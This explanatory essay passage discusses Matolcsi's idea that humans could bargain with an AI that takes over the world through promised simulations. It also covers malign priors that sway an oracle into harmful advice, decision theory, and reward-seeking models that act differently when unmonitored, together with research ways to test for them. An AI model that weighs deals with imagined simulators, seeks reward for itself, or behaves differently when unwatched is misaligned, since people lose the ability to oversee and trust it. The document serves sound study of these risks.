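Matolcsi saw that an AI that only wants to survive might conquer the universe, run many simulations of its early life and let all its copies live for ever. He didn't know how to reason about this. It would be a good defence in the survival example, where refusing left the AI with an average survival chance of about 25 per cent. If the real AI adds 999,000 copies and lets them all survive, the average rises to about 99.9 per cent. This works only because survival takes few resources. An AI that wants a universe for itself can't give one to each of its copies. Matolcsi thought that sparing humans would still be worthwhile, since the AI gives up little by doing so and improves its chances if humans are simulating it.

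Other simulators might reward conduct that conflicts with what humans want. A commenter asked why a paperclip-maker would not simulate young AIs and reward those that changed their goals to making paperclips. If many simulators did this, an AI might adopt whichever goal satisfied the most of them.

The rivals don't have to be AIs. Another commenter imagined that the ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20 per cent chance of producing an aligned superintelligence, while humans had a 0.01 per cent chance. The crocodiles' successors would then have 2,000 times as much measure to bargain with. A young AI might commit itself early, as Matolcsi's rule requires, but commit to finding out what the most powerful group of simulators wanted.

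Matolcsi replied to a similar point about crows that no crow 50 million years ago had hoped for simulations to protect its kind. Some people alive today might survive into a future with vast resources and remember fearing that an AI would kill their families. He has since suggested that an AI could begin with the parties easiest to identify, such as the winners of the AI race in branches that split off after the release of ChatGPT. After making a deal, they could look for more distant partners, though it would be harder to guess what those partners wanted.

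Greenblatt thinks that an AI that can be swayed by such simulations might lose everything it has. Running simulations takes few resources compared with what a universe contains, so others would keep making such offers until influencing the AI took as many resources as it gained them. Humans could not expect to get much from the AI while giving up little. He thinks it would be more sensible to trade with whoever ends up with the AI's resources. Another commenter expects that such an AI would never take over the world, because others would learn to exploit it first.

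The usual reason for refusing extortion is that giving in invites more of it. Matolcsi accepted that competition from other simulators would probably defeat his plan to get a whole world from an AI that only wanted to survive. But he thought that an AI might consider humans first, as the most obvious simulators, and that its later bad deals might not matter to the people it had already spared.

A later discussion on LessWrong gives a reason why humans might have an early advantage with a CDT agent. Such an agent doesn't go looking for distant traders, so those traders can't expect a payment to influence it until it learns about them. Humans, though, can write their offer where the AI will read it.

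### The argument about malign priors

Simulators could also influence a machine that only makes predictions. The Solomonoff prior is an idealised starting point for prediction. It considers every program that could have produced what the predictor has seen and gives more weight to shorter programs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this prior is malign because some short programs describe universes whose inhabitants could simulate the predictor to change its forecasts, and so influence anyone who relied on those forecasts.

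*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* (2024) gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior. Humans must either fight their alien neighbours or accept an unjust treaty, and they ask a superintelligent oracle which choice their president will approve of ten years later. Ordinary reasoning favours war. But the oracle thinks it is probably in a simulation, because simulators would be especially interested in such a decision. It also thinks that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values, so the simulators probably share them. The simulators would therefore show it a satisfied president if it advised accepting the treaty and a dissatisfied one if it advised war. The oracle predicts that the president will approve of the treaty, and the humans give up their territory.

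The post attributes this partly to asking for probabilities. Even if most copies of the oracle are in simulations, a real decision may affect a large part of a universe, while a decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects very little. Suppose there are 999 simulated decisions for each real one, and each simulated decision controls a millionth as much. Together, the simulated decisions matter about a thousandth as much as the real one. The oracle should give advice that is good in the real world, unless the simulators will also give a large enough reward in their own universe to change the total. An AI that reasons like this responds to the size of the reward that Matolcsi's simulators give, however many copies they run.

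In another LessWrong discussion of malign priors, one participant proposed refusing to do what the simulators want, because they would intervene only if the predictor would respond (the dependence condition). Another participant objected that a predictor needs beliefs to work out whether refusing would help, and the simulators may already have influenced those beliefs. The predictor could not tell a planted belief from any other. The first participant suggested comparing how likely the simulation would be if the agent took it seriously with how likely it would be if the agent did not, but had no formal method for doing this. The objector did not see how an agent could ignore part of its own model of the world.

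Following CDT would not protect the predictor either, since distant simulators can influence an agent that does not try to influence them. One participant thought the agent would learn its mistake when a promised reward failed to arrive, but added that an empty threat might stay believable longer than an empty promise. Someone who always gives in never finds out whether the punishment would have come. Another replied that by the time a promise fails, the agent may already have done something irreversible, such as handing over power. Matolcsi's AI would also have permanently changed its own code before seeing any sign of a reward.

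### Whether a real AI would reason like this

Much of the disagreement about Matolcsi's proposal concerns which decision theory an AI that took over the world would follow. His critics mostly assumed that it would follow something like UDT, and that running many simulations would therefore achieve nothing. Matolcsi thought they were far too confident, because the first such AI might follow something like CDT, which he considered very common among humans. A critic disagreed that it was common, citing the way people naturally respond to threats. Greenblatt expected that any AI that took simulation arguments seriously would have a better decision theory than CDT.

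Wei Dai no longer fully endorses UDT. In the same discussion, he said he still preferred it to any other specific approach, but that it had many unsolved problems and somebody might find something better. He was even more opposed to building it into AIs, because an AI that followed UDT might never see a reason to stop. Another participant rejected UDT because he cared only about the real world and saw no reason to act for the sake of worlds that didn't exist.

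An AI might also ignore the argument. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to give up a planet in front of it for the sake of simulators it has never seen. He guesses that such an AI would be too unsophisticated to take over, but he notes that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never take a simulation argument seriously. One commenter thought that AIs would not share people's confusion about simulations unless somebody designed them to, and that designing them that way would leave them open to other kinds of exploitation.

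Researchers can study a less exotic part of this question in the AIs they train. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do what its makers want or to seek the reward itself. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, a LessWrong post from February 2026 that links to Matolcsi's proposal, is about the second kind of model.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, places these models in a wider class called fitness-seekers. Its *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines them as AIs that seek influence through deployment, or something that leads fairly directly to it, such as reward. Schemers instead want something that such influence would let them achieve. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that other AIs or people trying to take power could easily win over many fitness-seekers, because it often takes so little to satisfy them. It adds that fitness-seekers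 might even respond to remote incentives from someone with no access to the AI project. That would help Matolcsi's simulators, but also their rivals.

Whether a distant reward can influence a model depends partly on when the model wants it. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* concludes that training most favours models that seek reward within the current episode, meaning a single attempt at a task. A model that cared only about that reward would have no interest in planets it might receive later. Simulators could influence it only by simulating the episode and controlling the reward within it. According to the post, it is moderately likely that training will instead produce models that seek reward beyond the episode and behave well in training to protect that goal. Such models would be more open to an offer like Matolcsi's.

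Ordinary tests can't easily show which of these a model has learned, since both may produce the same behaviour in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a method from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, that measures how far a model acts to get reward by giving it contrasting beliefs. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that researchers need such beliefs because a model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is overseeing it. For example, researchers might train a model to believe that nobody monitors it in a certain setting or that graders reward a certain behaviour.

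The same list of problems describes a test that takes fewer resources, in which researchers edit the model's written reasoning. They could insert a supposed memory that OpenAI's leaders prefer single quotation marks but the automatic grader prefers double ones, and see which the model uses. This works less well if the model does part of its reasoning without writing it down.

These examples concern nearby graders and monitors. To study distant incentives, researchers could train one copy of a model to believe future simulators will reward some harmless behaviour, and another to believe they will reward the opposite. If the two copies behaved differently, that would be evidence that such promises can influence the model. The difference would not show whether the promise was a threat or a trade, because an AI would comply under CDT whether it averages over its copies or adds them up.
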